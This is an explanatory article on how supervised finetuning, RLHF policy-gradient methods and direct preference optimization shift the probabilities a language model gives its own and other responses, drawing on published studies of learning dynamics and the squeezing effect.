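# How preference-based finetuning changes the likelihood of a model's own outputs compared with supervised finetuning

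## How do supervised and preference-based finetuning differ?

A large language model assigns a probability to every text that could follow a given prompt. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, fits those probabilities to a very large body of text. Finetuning, a shorter stage, then shifts probability from some responses to others so that the model answers questions, follows instructions or solves problems.

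Developers finetune models in two broad ways, usually in sequence. In supervised finetuning (SFT), they collect responses that someone has judged good and train the model to make them more probable. In preference-based finetuning, they collect judgements that one response is better than another, or scores that imply such judgements, and train the model to make the better responses more probable and the worse ones less probable. Unlike SFT, preference-based finetuning therefore trains against specific responses, which creates a new problem because lowering the probability of one response does not determine which others should become more probable.

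### The probability of a response

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, the network outputs one real number for each token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. A function called the softmax turns the logits $a_1, a_2, \dots$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

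$$p_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

Because the probabilities must sum to one, no token can gain unless others lose.

The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The letter $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning, where a "policy" is whatever chooses the actions. The product is the likelihood of the response, and it is nearly always tiny. For example, a response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a likelihood of about seven in ten billion. Researchers therefore work with its natural logarithm, the log-likelihood, which turns the product into a sum and is about −21 in this example.

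### What supervised finetuning does to the logits

The SFT loss is the negative log-likelihood of the example response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Supervised finetuning uses the same loss as pretraining, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The data differ, and finetuning masks the prompt's tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to write answers rather than users' questions.

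To see what one training step does, take a single position where the example has token $k$. Its log-probability is $a_k - \log \sum_j e^{a_j}$. Differentiating the loss with respect to each logit gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}}{\partial a_i} = p_i - \mathbb{1}[i = k]$$

which is the predicted distribution minus the target. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the example contains the second. The gradient is (0.6, −0.7, 0.1). Training moves against the gradient, so the second logit rises by 0.7 times the step size while the first falls by 0.6 and the third by 0.1. As the target's probability approaches one, the whole update fades to nothing.

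So SFT does lower some tokens, but indiscriminately. A rival token loses in proportion to its current probability, whether it would have begun an error or an equally good answer in different words. No term in the loss singles out a particular response for lowering, and a response that nobody put in the dataset affects the loss only by taking up probability. (The formula also treats the logits as if training could move them freely. In a real network every prompt shares the same parameters, so an update for one response changes the logits for others too.)

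### Preference pairs, reward models and the KL penalty

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a judgement of which response is better. The better one is the chosen response, $y_c$, and the other is the rejected response, $y_r$. Preference pairs are appealing partly because relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observe in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

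The classic way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, described the steps that many later projects copied: SFT, then training a reward model, then reinforcement learning against that reward model.

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number, $r(x, y)$, for a prompt and response. Developers fit it with the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, which sets the probability that a judge prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$ at

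$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, while a response whose reward is higher by 2 is preferred with a probability of about 88%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded preference, summed over the pairs. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the loss. This matters for the later derivation of direct preference optimization.

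Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The second term, the KL penalty, measures how far the model has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy that developers usually take at the end of SFT. A larger $\beta$ holds the two closer together. The penalty is an average over the trained model's own samples, so it grows when the model often writes responses that have low probability under the reference model. It is much less sensitive to responses that the model has stopped writing.

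A reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was trained on, so without the penalty the language model may drift to responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty helps keep outputs varied. Ordinary SFT has no such penalty. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) derives the SFT loss from an objective that includes a KL penalty, and shows that the penalty becomes a constant in the derivation and so does not affect the gradient. RLHF does not always include the penalty either. Lambert reports that many recent recipes for training reasoning models turn it off.

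### Policy gradients also lower responses

The expected reward is an average over sampled text, and one cannot differentiate through the act of picking a token. Policy-gradient methods get around this by weighting log-likelihood gradients with scores. Leaving the KL term aside, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r(x, y) - b\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]$$

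In practice, the trainer samples a response from the model, scores it, and subtracts a baseline $b$, typically an estimate of the average reward for that prompt. The result is the response's advantage, which the trainer multiplies by the same log-likelihood gradient that SFT would use. A response with a positive advantage receives something like a weighted SFT update, while a negative advantage makes the update push the response's likelihood down. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) calls any such explicit downward push a negative gradient.

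The negative sign is partly bookkeeping, because subtracting the baseline reduces noise but leaves the expected gradient unchanged, since $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)] = 0$. If whole responses are treated as the items in one big softmax, the expected gradient on the logit of response $i$ is its probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward, with or without a baseline. The expected update therefore lowers the logits of below-average responses in both cases. With rewards of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, dropping the baseline turns the update into SFT on the right answers alone.

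But the equivalence holds only on average, over fresh samples. In practice, a trainer draws a handful of responses per prompt and often takes several steps on them. It then matters whether training lowers the probability of a sampled wrong answer directly, or only as a side effect of raising the probability of a right answer when one is sampled.

Two policy-gradient methods matter most for language models. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), trains a second network to predict the expected reward at each token and uses that prediction as the baseline. It also limits how far one batch of samples can move the model. Let $\rho_t$ be a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model sampled it. For each token PPO maximises

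$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1 - \varepsilon, 1 + \varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

where $A_t$ is the token's advantage. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the upward push on a good token stops once it is 1.2 times as probable as when sampled, and the downward push on a bad token stops at 0.8 times. The clipping works in one direction only. If a bad token has become more probable since sampling, perhaps because an update for some other response carried it along, the downward push stays on in full.

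Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the second network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and computes each answer's advantage from the group itself:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

GRPO gives every token in an answer that answer's advantage, and otherwise resembles PPO, including its clipping. For example, if a model produces eight answers to a mathematics problem, and the two right answers get a reward of 1 and the six wrong ones get 0, the mean reward is 0.25. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The advantages always sum to zero, so GRPO cannot give some answers positive advantages without giving others negative ones. When all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards provide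 no training signal.

### Direct preference optimization

RLHF is laborious because it requires a separate reward model and text generation throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues removed both requirements with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs with a loss almost as simple as SFT's.

Their derivation starts from the RLHF objective with its KL penalty. For any reward function, the model that maximises this objective has a known form:

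$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

That is, each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The normaliser $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response, which makes it hopelessly expensive to compute. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation around to express the reward through the model:

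$$r(x, y) = \beta\big(\ell^*(y) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y) + \log Z(x)\big)$$

Here $\ell^*$ and $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ are the log-likelihoods of a response to the prompt $x$ under the optimal model and the reference model. Below, $\ell_\theta$ is the response's log-likelihood under the model in training.

Bradley–Terry needs only the gap between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains depends on the margin, the log-likelihood of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Write $m$ for the model's margin minus the reference model's margin:

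$$m = \big[\ell_\theta(y_c) - \ell_\theta(y_r)\big] - \big[\ell_{\text{ref}}(y_c) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y_r)\big]$$

The DPO loss and its gradient, averaged over the dataset, are then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta m)\big]$$

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\beta m)\big(\nabla_\theta \ell_\theta(y_c) - \nabla_\theta \ell_\theta(y_r)\big)\Big]$$

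The update has two opposed terms, both multiplied by the weight $\sigma(-\beta m)$, where $m$ is the margin. The first term raises the likelihood of the chosen response, as SFT would. The second is an SFT update with its sign reversed, which lowers the likelihood of the rejected response. When training starts from the reference model, $m$ is zero and the weight is one half. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight falls to 0.12 if the margin grows by 20 and rises to 0.88 if the margin falls by 20. Pairs that the model already separates well therefore contribute little to the update.

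In DPO, the contributions from any opening tokens that the two responses share cancel out. At the first position where the responses differ, the predicted distribution cancels too, so before scaling by the common weight, the update adds 1 to the chosen token's logit, subtracts 1 from the rejected token's and leaves all others unchanged. This push fades only as the margin between the two responses grows, whereas in SFT the push on a token fades as that token becomes probable. After the first difference, the two responses have different preceding text, so each term acts on its own predictions.

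The loss does not fix the level of either likelihood. If the chosen log-likelihood rises by 10 and the rejected one falls by 10, then $m$ is 20. It is also 20 if the chosen one falls by 10 and the rejected one falls by 30. Lambert notes that in practice both often fall.

Explicit penalties on unwanted text are older than DPO. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov et al., 2019) added a loss term $-\log(1 - p)$ for each unwanted token, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. One version applied this penalty to repeated phrases in the model's own continuations.

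### Whose responses does the penalty fall on?

Tajwar and colleagues distinguish two properties of these methods that are often conflated. The first is whether the training responses come from the current model (on-policy) or from an older model, another model or people (off-policy). The second is whether the update contains a negative gradient. A method can use on-policy responses without a negative gradient, and vice versa.

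The clearest example of the first without the second is SFT on filtered samples, also called best-of-N or rejection sampling. The developer has the model write N responses to each prompt, keeps the one that a reward model scores highest, and runs ordinary SFT on it. The developer discards the other responses, which affect training only by being left out.

| Method | Samples from the current model? | Negative gradient? | What the update explicitly lowers |
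|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | No | No | Nothing |
| SFT on filtered own samples (best-of-N) | Yes, if the developer redraws the samples as training proceeds; no, if they come from one initial draw | No | Nothing |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | No | Yes | The rejected response in each pair, whatever its source |
| PPO | Yes | Yes | Sampled tokens with a negative advantage |
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Sampled answers that score below their group's average |

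In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) split the DPO loss into a positive part for the chosen response and a negative part for the rejected one, which together have the same gradient as the original loss. The clipped losses of PPO and GRPO split exactly into positive and negative parts according to the sign of the advantage. The SFT loss has only a positive part.

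The DPO row is the easiest to misread, because the rejected responses may not be the current model's own outputs. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline, both responses in a pair come from the reference model, but the model being trained begins to differ from the reference model at the first update. They also acknowledge that practitioners would rather reuse public preference datasets than generate and label new responses, in which case the rejected responses may come from another source.

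Lambert gives the example of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two openly documented models whose developers took chosen responses from Qwen 3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen 3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size. The negative gradient therefore applies to text from a small, weak model, including text that the model being trained might almost never produce. The developers of Tülu 3, by contrast, mixed completions from the model they were finetuning into a larger pool.

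DPO is therefore called off-policy because of the data it usually trains on, not because of its loss. Online DPO uses the same loss but samples new pairs from the current model during training and has a judge or reward model rank them. Like PPO and GRPO, it samples and scores answers as the model trains. PPO and GRPO are not perfectly on-policy, because their implementations commonly take one to four gradient steps on each batch before sampling again. Any steps after the first use answers from a slightly older version of the model.

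## What does training on good answers alone do to the model's bad ones?

When supervised finetuning makes one response more probable, it must take probability from others. That probability comes mainly from responses that were already likely, and the loss function has no term that specifically penalizes bad ones.

Take the earlier example of three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, where the training example contains the second. With a step size of 0.1, one update changes the probabilities to about 0.573, 0.326 and 0.1004. The third token has gained slightly, even though its logit fell. This happens because a token's log-probability changes by the change in its own logit minus the average change over the vocabulary, weighted by probability:

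$$\Delta \log p_i \approx \Delta a_i - \sum_j p_j\, \Delta a_j$$

The first token's logit fell six times as far as the third's, which lowered the average. If the first token would have begun a good answer in different words and the third would have begun an error, the update has made the good alternative less likely and the error more likely.

*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) traces this limitation to SFT's training target. At each position, SFT assigns a target probability of one to the recorded token and zero to every other token, although the recorded token is rarely the only valid continuation. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) analyses a single training step in a simplified model and finds that when a question has several answers, the dominant "head" answer receives most of the update and the "tail" answers receive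 smaller positive ones.

This analysis assumes that each position has its own logits, but in a real network the positions share parameters. A rejected response also usually has a lot in common with the chosen one, since both answer the same prompt in the same language and often in the same format.

In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) finetuned OPT-350M, a tiny model by current standards, on only the chosen responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies. They left the rejected responses out of training, but the log-likelihood of those responses rose along with that of the chosen ones and was sometimes higher.

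Hong and colleagues attributed the rise in the likelihood of rejected responses to the absence of a penalty, since the loss contains only the log-probabilities of the recorded tokens. The loss does not penalize whole rejected responses, although the softmax does lower the probability of rival tokens at each position. But a missing penalty would explain only why the likelihood of rejected responses doesn't fall. Explaining why it rises requires knowing how an update on one text changes the likelihood of another.

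### How an update on one response reaches another

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derived an approximate formula for this. Suppose the model takes one gradient step on a context $x_u$ whose recorded next token is $y_u$. In some other context $x_o$, the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens then change by

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(x_o)\, \mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\, \mathcal{G}(x_u, y_u)$$

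where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

The error signal $\mathcal{G}$ is the predicted distribution minus the target. This is the SFT gradient from before, (0.6, −0.7, 0.1) in the three-token example. The kernel $\mathcal{K}$ converts a push on the logits in the trained context into a push on the logits in the observed context. Each entry of $\mathcal{K}$ is the dot product of the parameter gradients of two logits, one from each context, so it is large when the same parameters strongly affect both logits. $\mathcal{A}$ turns changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities by subtracting the probability-weighted average, as in the formula at the start of this section.

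For example, suppose the two contexts have identical predictions and the kernel halves every update. The second token then also becomes more probable in the observed context, by about half as much, whether or not it belongs there. If the kernel is zero, the predictions in the observed context don't change.

Ren and Sutherland illustrate the effect with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Training it on a picture of a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for a picture of a 9, because the two look alike, but hardly affects its predictions for dissimilar digits. For a language model, the context is the prompt plus the response so far, and the change in the prediction at one token of the observed response is the sum of the effects of every token in the trained response. This sum is manageable because SFT uses the recorded tokens as context rather than tokens the model generates.

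The formula describes one small step, so to explain a whole training run, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable. They checked this directly for the digit classifier, using 20 pictures of each digit. The kernel's size changed a good deal during training, but the ranking of which digits influenced which was fairly steady after the first 30 or so epochs (passes through the data). Calculating the kernel for a language model would have taken too much compute, so they tracked only a lower bound on its size, which was also relatively stable.

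It is unclear how far this holds in general. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that regularizing a model towards its pretrained state can keep the kernel constant during finetuning. Ordinary SFT has no such regularization. But Ren and Sutherland rely on a weaker assumption than a constant kernel, and they use the formula mostly to predict which likelihoods will rise and which will fall.

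### Fourteen kinds of response

To test those predictions, Ren and Sutherland drew 5,000 training examples from each of two preference datasets, Anthropic-HH (another name for HH-RLHF) and UltraFeedback. Each example has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, but SFT used only the prompt and the chosen response. They finetuned Pythia models in four sizes, from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion parameters.

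They then picked 500 of the training prompts as probes and assembled 14 kinds of response to each. These included the chosen and rejected responses, rephrasings of both, the model's answer before finetuning, chosen responses to other questions, a random English sentence, and two kinds of shuffled words. After every 25 updates, or 100 examples, they measured the average log-likelihood of each kind.

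| Response to the probed prompt | Log-likelihood during SFT on the chosen responses |
|---|---|
| The chosen response | Rises throughout |
| The rejected response | Rises slightly, then falls |
| ChatGPT's rephrasings of the chosen response | Rise slightly, then fall |
| A chosen response to a question outside the training set | Rises slightly, then falls |
| A random English sentence | Rises slightly, then falls |
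| A chosen response to another training question | Rises throughout, but more slowly than the right one |
| The chosen response with its words shuffled | Falls throughout |

In one run, the average log-likelihood of the chosen responses rose from about −130 to −90 within eight epochs. The trends were similar across five models. They also fit Hong and colleagues' results, if the simultaneous rise in their experiment corresponds to the early phase here. The later fall came as the models trained repeatedly on the same 5,000 examples.

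SFT eventually lowered the likelihood of the rejected responses, but it also lowered the likelihood of good rephrasings of the chosen responses. Rephrasings of the chosen response fell more slowly than the model's original answer, while rephrasings of the rejected response fell about as fast as the original answer. When Ren and Sutherland trained on the rejected responses instead, the pattern reversed. SFT favoured text similar to its training data over less similar text, whether that data consisted of chosen or rejected responses.

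Training on a response does not always have the most influence on the texts closest to it in meaning. In the study, training on ChatGPT's rephrasing of a response had more influence on other ChatGPT texts than on the original response. If style matters this much, a fluent wrong answer in the style of the training data might gain more likelihood than a correct answer in another style, although the study did not test this.

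Ren and Sutherland explain the curves by two opposing pressures. Learning the chosen response raises the probability of similar responses and lowers that of everything else, because probabilities must sum to one. For ordinary English, the upward pressure is stronger at first. As the chosen response becomes likely, the error signal shrinks and the upward pressure weakens until the downward pressure exceeds it. Responses that more closely resemble the training data should therefore start to fall later. In most of their models, random English sentences did begin to fall sooner than chosen responses to unseen questions.

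The curves are better supported than this explanation of them. In the formula, the same error signal multiplies both pressures, so a weaker signal alone would slow a curve but not reverse it. The kinds of error that remain probably matter too. Early in training, the model can reduce its loss by learning what many answers share, such as the usual tone and opening of a reply. To reduce it further, the model has to learn wording specific to one chosen response, which lowers the probability of wording used in other answers. The study did not isolate this effect.

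The shuffled words raise a related difficulty. Ren and Sutherland expected the kernel between them and normal text to be very small, which would leave their likelihoods almost unchanged. But in an appendix, they report a large negative influence. Learning fluent English seems to have lowered the likelihood of shuffled English through the kernel, and not merely by default.

### Answers to the wrong question

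The oddest result in the table is that, after enough training, chosen responses to other training questions were still gaining likelihood when paired with the probed question, while faithful rephrasings of the right answer were losing it. Training on the probed question raises the likelihood of such a misplaced answer because the answer resembles that question's own chosen response. Training on the question the answer belongs to also raises it, because the answer is the target there.

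Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain some hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. After SFT, a model might answer one question with phrases or facts it learned for another. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls the explanation hypothetical and limits it to one type of hallucination. In Ren's example, a model is asked for Python code to calculate an F1 score, a measure of a classifier's accuracy. The model imports "fscore" from a popular library that has no such function, perhaps because forum posts in its training data used the name loosely.

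The evidence for the link is indirect. The experiments measured the likelihood of entire misplaced answers, which stayed very low, and did not count false claims in the models' outputs. The "fscore" example comes from pretraining text, so it illustrates a phrase leaking from one context into another but doesn't show that SFT caused it.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. In one experiment, SFT taught a model that Bergadena, an invented name that sounds like a city, is in Greece, and the model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the invented place had a name like "Loc_fcfb42" instead, this effect did not appear, even with many new facts. The damage therefore depended on overlap between the new item and the old ones, as a similarity kernel would predict. Here a new fact overwrote existing knowledge, which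 is a different failure from reusing a whole answer. Self-distillation, which limits how far the model's output distribution drifts during SFT, reduced the problem.

### When good and bad answers share their wording

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) extends the formula from single responses to classes of responses. It divides all possible responses into aligned and non-aligned, for example safe and unsafe, and tracks the total probability of the aligned ones.

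At a given point in a response, let $\pi$ be the model's distribution over the next token. Let $\tilde\pi^+$ be the same distribution restricted to cases where the finished response will be aligned, and $\tilde\pi^-$ its counterpart for non-aligned responses. If an update affected only the context it trained on, and treated every token there alike, SFT on data with next-token distribution $p$ would change the chance of an aligned response in proportion to

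$$P^+ P^-\, (\tilde\pi^+ - \tilde\pi^-)^\top (p - \pi)$$

where $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the current probabilities that the response will end up aligned or not. The full theorem inserts the kernel between the two brackets and sums over positions.

Huang and colleagues call the part with $p$ the driving force. It depends on how much more the training text resembles aligned responses than non-aligned ones. Tokens that are equally common in both contribute nothing to it, so good data can do little to reduce bad answers where they share wording with good ones. The part with $-\pi$, the rebound force, comes from the model's own predictions. Once the model is mostly aligned, this force works against alignment, and it is stronger when the aligned responses are very similar to one another.

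In one set of experiments, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B were trained with SFT on safe responses and then on unsafe ones. During the second stage, the proportion of safe answers quickly returned to roughly its original level, however long the first stage had lasted. Models trained on safe responses from a fixed template reached lower safety rates than models trained on more varied ones. The template-trained models also lost safety faster from the same level, even when the second stage used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety.

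Huang and colleagues first trained models on misaligned responses, then used SFT on benign ones to bring them back to about their original score. When they trained the models on misaligned data again, those with longer initial exposure relapsed faster. SFT on good answers had suppressed the bad ones in the models' outputs without restoring the original model. They could not measure the two forces directly at this scale, so they present these results as consistent with the theory. They never used a negative gradient, so it remains open whether penalising the bad answers would have had a more lasting effect.

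### Plausible wrong answers

For a factual question, the practical issue is whether the right answer ends up more likely than the most tempting wrong one. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, measured this on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school multiple-choice science questions. They finetuned Mistral-7B on up to 6,615 questions with their correct answers, then scored each option on 1,172 test questions by its likelihood per character. Accuracy rose from 60% to 66%. Correct answers became more likely and irrelevant ones less likely, but the likelihood of plausible wrong answers barely fell.

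*Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) reports that when a base model puts high probability on a wrong answer, the error tends to resist SFT. SFT pushes hardest on the most probable wrong tokens, but the push on any one logit is limited, and correcting a confident error takes a large change. If the wrong token has a probability of 0.99 and the right one 0.001, the right token's logit has to rise by almost 7 relative to the wrong one's before the two are equally likely. The proposed remedy is to continue pretraining on verified text about the disputed facts before returning to SFT.

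Hamdan and Yuret tried using the wrong answers instead. They finetuned a second copy of the base model, again with the SFT loss, on the same questions, each paired with a randomly chosen wrong option. To answer a test question, they subtracted each option's log-likelihood under this second model from its log-likelihood under the first, and picked the option with the highest difference. Accuracy rose to 81%, with similar gains for other models and on HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text.

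| Model and benchmark | Before finetuning | SFT on correct answers | With the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ARC-Challenge | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, ARC-Challenge | 63.7% | 64.1% | 80.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ARC-Challenge | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |
| Mistral-7B, HellaSwag | 83.2% | 84.7% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, HellaSwag | 84.6% | 83.6% | 95.7% |
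| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, HellaSwag | 73.1% | 72.5% | 90.7% |

With Mistral-7B, going from 64 to 128 wrong answers took only eight extra updates and added nearly 15 percentage points on ARC-Challenge, whereas doubling the number of correct answers added less than one on average. The correct answers were hardly necessary, since the learning curve looked much the same when Hamdan and Yuret replaced the model trained on them with the untouched base model.

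They argue that a few hundred wrong answers cannot contain much new science, so the base model must already have had the knowledge, hidden by the probability it gave to plausible alternatives. The likelihoods offer some support for this. The second model had trained on no correct answers, yet it made correct answers to the test questions less likely and wrong ones more likely. Plausible wrong options also worked best as training data, although even answers from an unrelated benchmark brought accuracy to 70%. Another possibility is that the second model partly learned how test writers phrase wrong options, which would help on a multiple-choice test and much less elsewhere.

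Both models learned by ordinary SFT, and the wrong answers counted against an option only in the subtraction at test time. Neither model received a penalty for wrong answers during training, so the result is not evidence about the effect of such penalties. Hamdan and Yuret note that the pair cannot easily generate text, so they tested it only on multiple-choice questions.

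## Where does the probability go when an answer is penalised?

Preference-based finetuning penalises answers during training, unlike Hamdan and Yuret's subtraction at test time, so any probability it takes from one answer must go to others. Most of it tends to go to answers that were already likely. If the penalised answer was already unlikely, answers that were not penalised can lose probability too.

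### One penalty on four tokens

A penalty reverses the SFT update. With step size $\eta$ and penalised token $k$, each logit changes by

$$\Delta a_i = \eta\,\big(p_i - \mathbb{1}[i = k]\big)$$

Penalising a token adds the step size times each token's probability to that token's logit, and also subtracts the full step size from the penalised token's logit. Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and the step size is 1, which is much larger than in real training but makes the changes easy to see.

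| Token | Before | After a penalty on D | After a penalty on A | After an SFT step on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.708 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.208 | 0.362 | 0.531 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.072 | 0.125 | 0.091 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.013 | 0.059 | 0.048 |

Penalising A has roughly the desired effect, lowering A's probability by about 0.15 and raising that of every other token. Penalising D lowers D's probability by less than 0.04, yet A's rises by almost 0.11, with the difference coming from B and C, which were not penalised. The SFT step on B instead raises B's probability, almost entirely by lowering A's.

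The earlier formula for changes in log-probability shows when an unpenalised token loses out. For a small step, token $i$ gains only if

$$p_i + p_k > \sum_j p_j^2$$

The right-hand side is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution match, so it is high when the distribution is peaked. Here it is 0.435. When D is penalised, another token gains probability only if it already has more than 0.385, which is true only of A. When A is penalised, $p_k$ alone exceeds 0.435, so all the other tokens gain.

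Repeating the penalty makes the problem worse. After five such penalties on D, A has a probability of 0.98, and B has fallen from 0.25 to about 0.016. Unlike an SFT update, which shrinks as its target's probability approaches 1, this update does not shrink as D's probability approaches 0. D's logit keeps falling by nearly the full step size, while A's rises by a growing fraction of it.

### The squeezing effect

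Ren and Sutherland named this pattern the squeezing effect and analysed it in a linear classifier with a softmax output. For any starting distribution, the penalised option loses probability and the most likely of the remaining options gains, since no other logit rises by more. They also say the lost probability is guaranteed to go "largely" to that option, but they prove only that it gains. By their own calculation, when the starting distribution is uniform, penalising one option benefits all the others equally.

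The remaining effects are trends. Likely options tend to gain probability, and unlikely ones tend to lose it. As the distribution becomes more peaked, fewer options gain, until only the most likely one does. When the target is less likely, more of the other options lose probability. The inequality above explains the last two trends, because a peaked distribution raises the right-hand side and an unlikely target lowers the left.

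Ren and Sutherland ran a simulation with 50 options, in which most of the probability was on options 5 to 11. When they penalised option 11, the most likely, its probability moved to options 6, 9 and 10, and the rest hardly changed. When they instead penalised option 42, whose probability was about one in 100,000, option 11 rose sharply and everything else fell, including options 6, 9 and 10. A language model's distribution over the next token is usually closer to the second case than to a uniform distribution, since only a few of the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary make sense at any given position.

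Ren offers an intuition for why the most likely option gains probability. An update can lower a softmax probability by reducing its numerator or increasing its denominator. Raising the highest logit increases the denominator fastest, because the exponential function is steeper at larger values.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduced the effect in a similarly minimal softmax model, without language or sequences. Penalising an unlikely option caused extreme squeezing, after which the update almost stopped, with a change of only about three millionths. This fits the arithmetic, since an option that already has nearly all the probability can gain very little more, even though the log-probabilities of the others can keep falling.

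The effect of a penalty also depends on where the penalised tokens come from. If they are drawn from a distribution $q$, logit $i$ changes by $\eta\,(p_i - q_i)$ on average. This average is zero if $q$ is the model's own distribution and every sample gets the same penalty. Penalties on other text raise the logits of tokens that are more likely under the model than in that text and lower the logits of tokens that are less likely, which is why off-policy rejected responses are the main worry.

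### Where the probability went during DPO

Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on the same datasets and tracked the same kinds of response as in their SFT experiments. The gap between chosen and rejected log-likelihoods kept growing, as intended, but nearly every response they tracked became less likely, including the chosen ones. In most models, the likelihood of the chosen responses rose at first, then fell more slowly than that of the rejected ones.

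DPO's effects on individual responses were still visible within this general decline. Rejected responses fell in likelihood faster than their rephrasings, and chosen responses fell more slowly than theirs. Rephrasings of rejected responses also fell faster than rephrasings of chosen ones, although neither kind appeared in training. So the effects of the two terms of the DPO update spread to similar text in the expected directions, but something else was lowering the likelihood of almost everything measured.

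To find the missing probability, Ren and Sutherland gave the model the preceding words at each position in the chosen responses and recorded the log-probability of its most likely next token. The sum of these values rose from about −113 to −63 over eight epochs. By comparison, SFT raised the log-likelihood of the chosen responses by about 40. Ren reports the same trend when the preceding words came from a random sequence, which suggests that probability also became concentrated on the most likely token in contexts unlike the training data.

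This is good evidence that predictions became more peaked, but the greedy tokens do not form a response that the model would write. Each one is predicted from the preceding words of the chosen response rather than from the earlier greedy tokens, and the most likely token at a position can change during training. The sum therefore measures how concentrated the predictions are along a given text. The squeezing effect would raise this sum, but so would any other process that sharpens the predictions.

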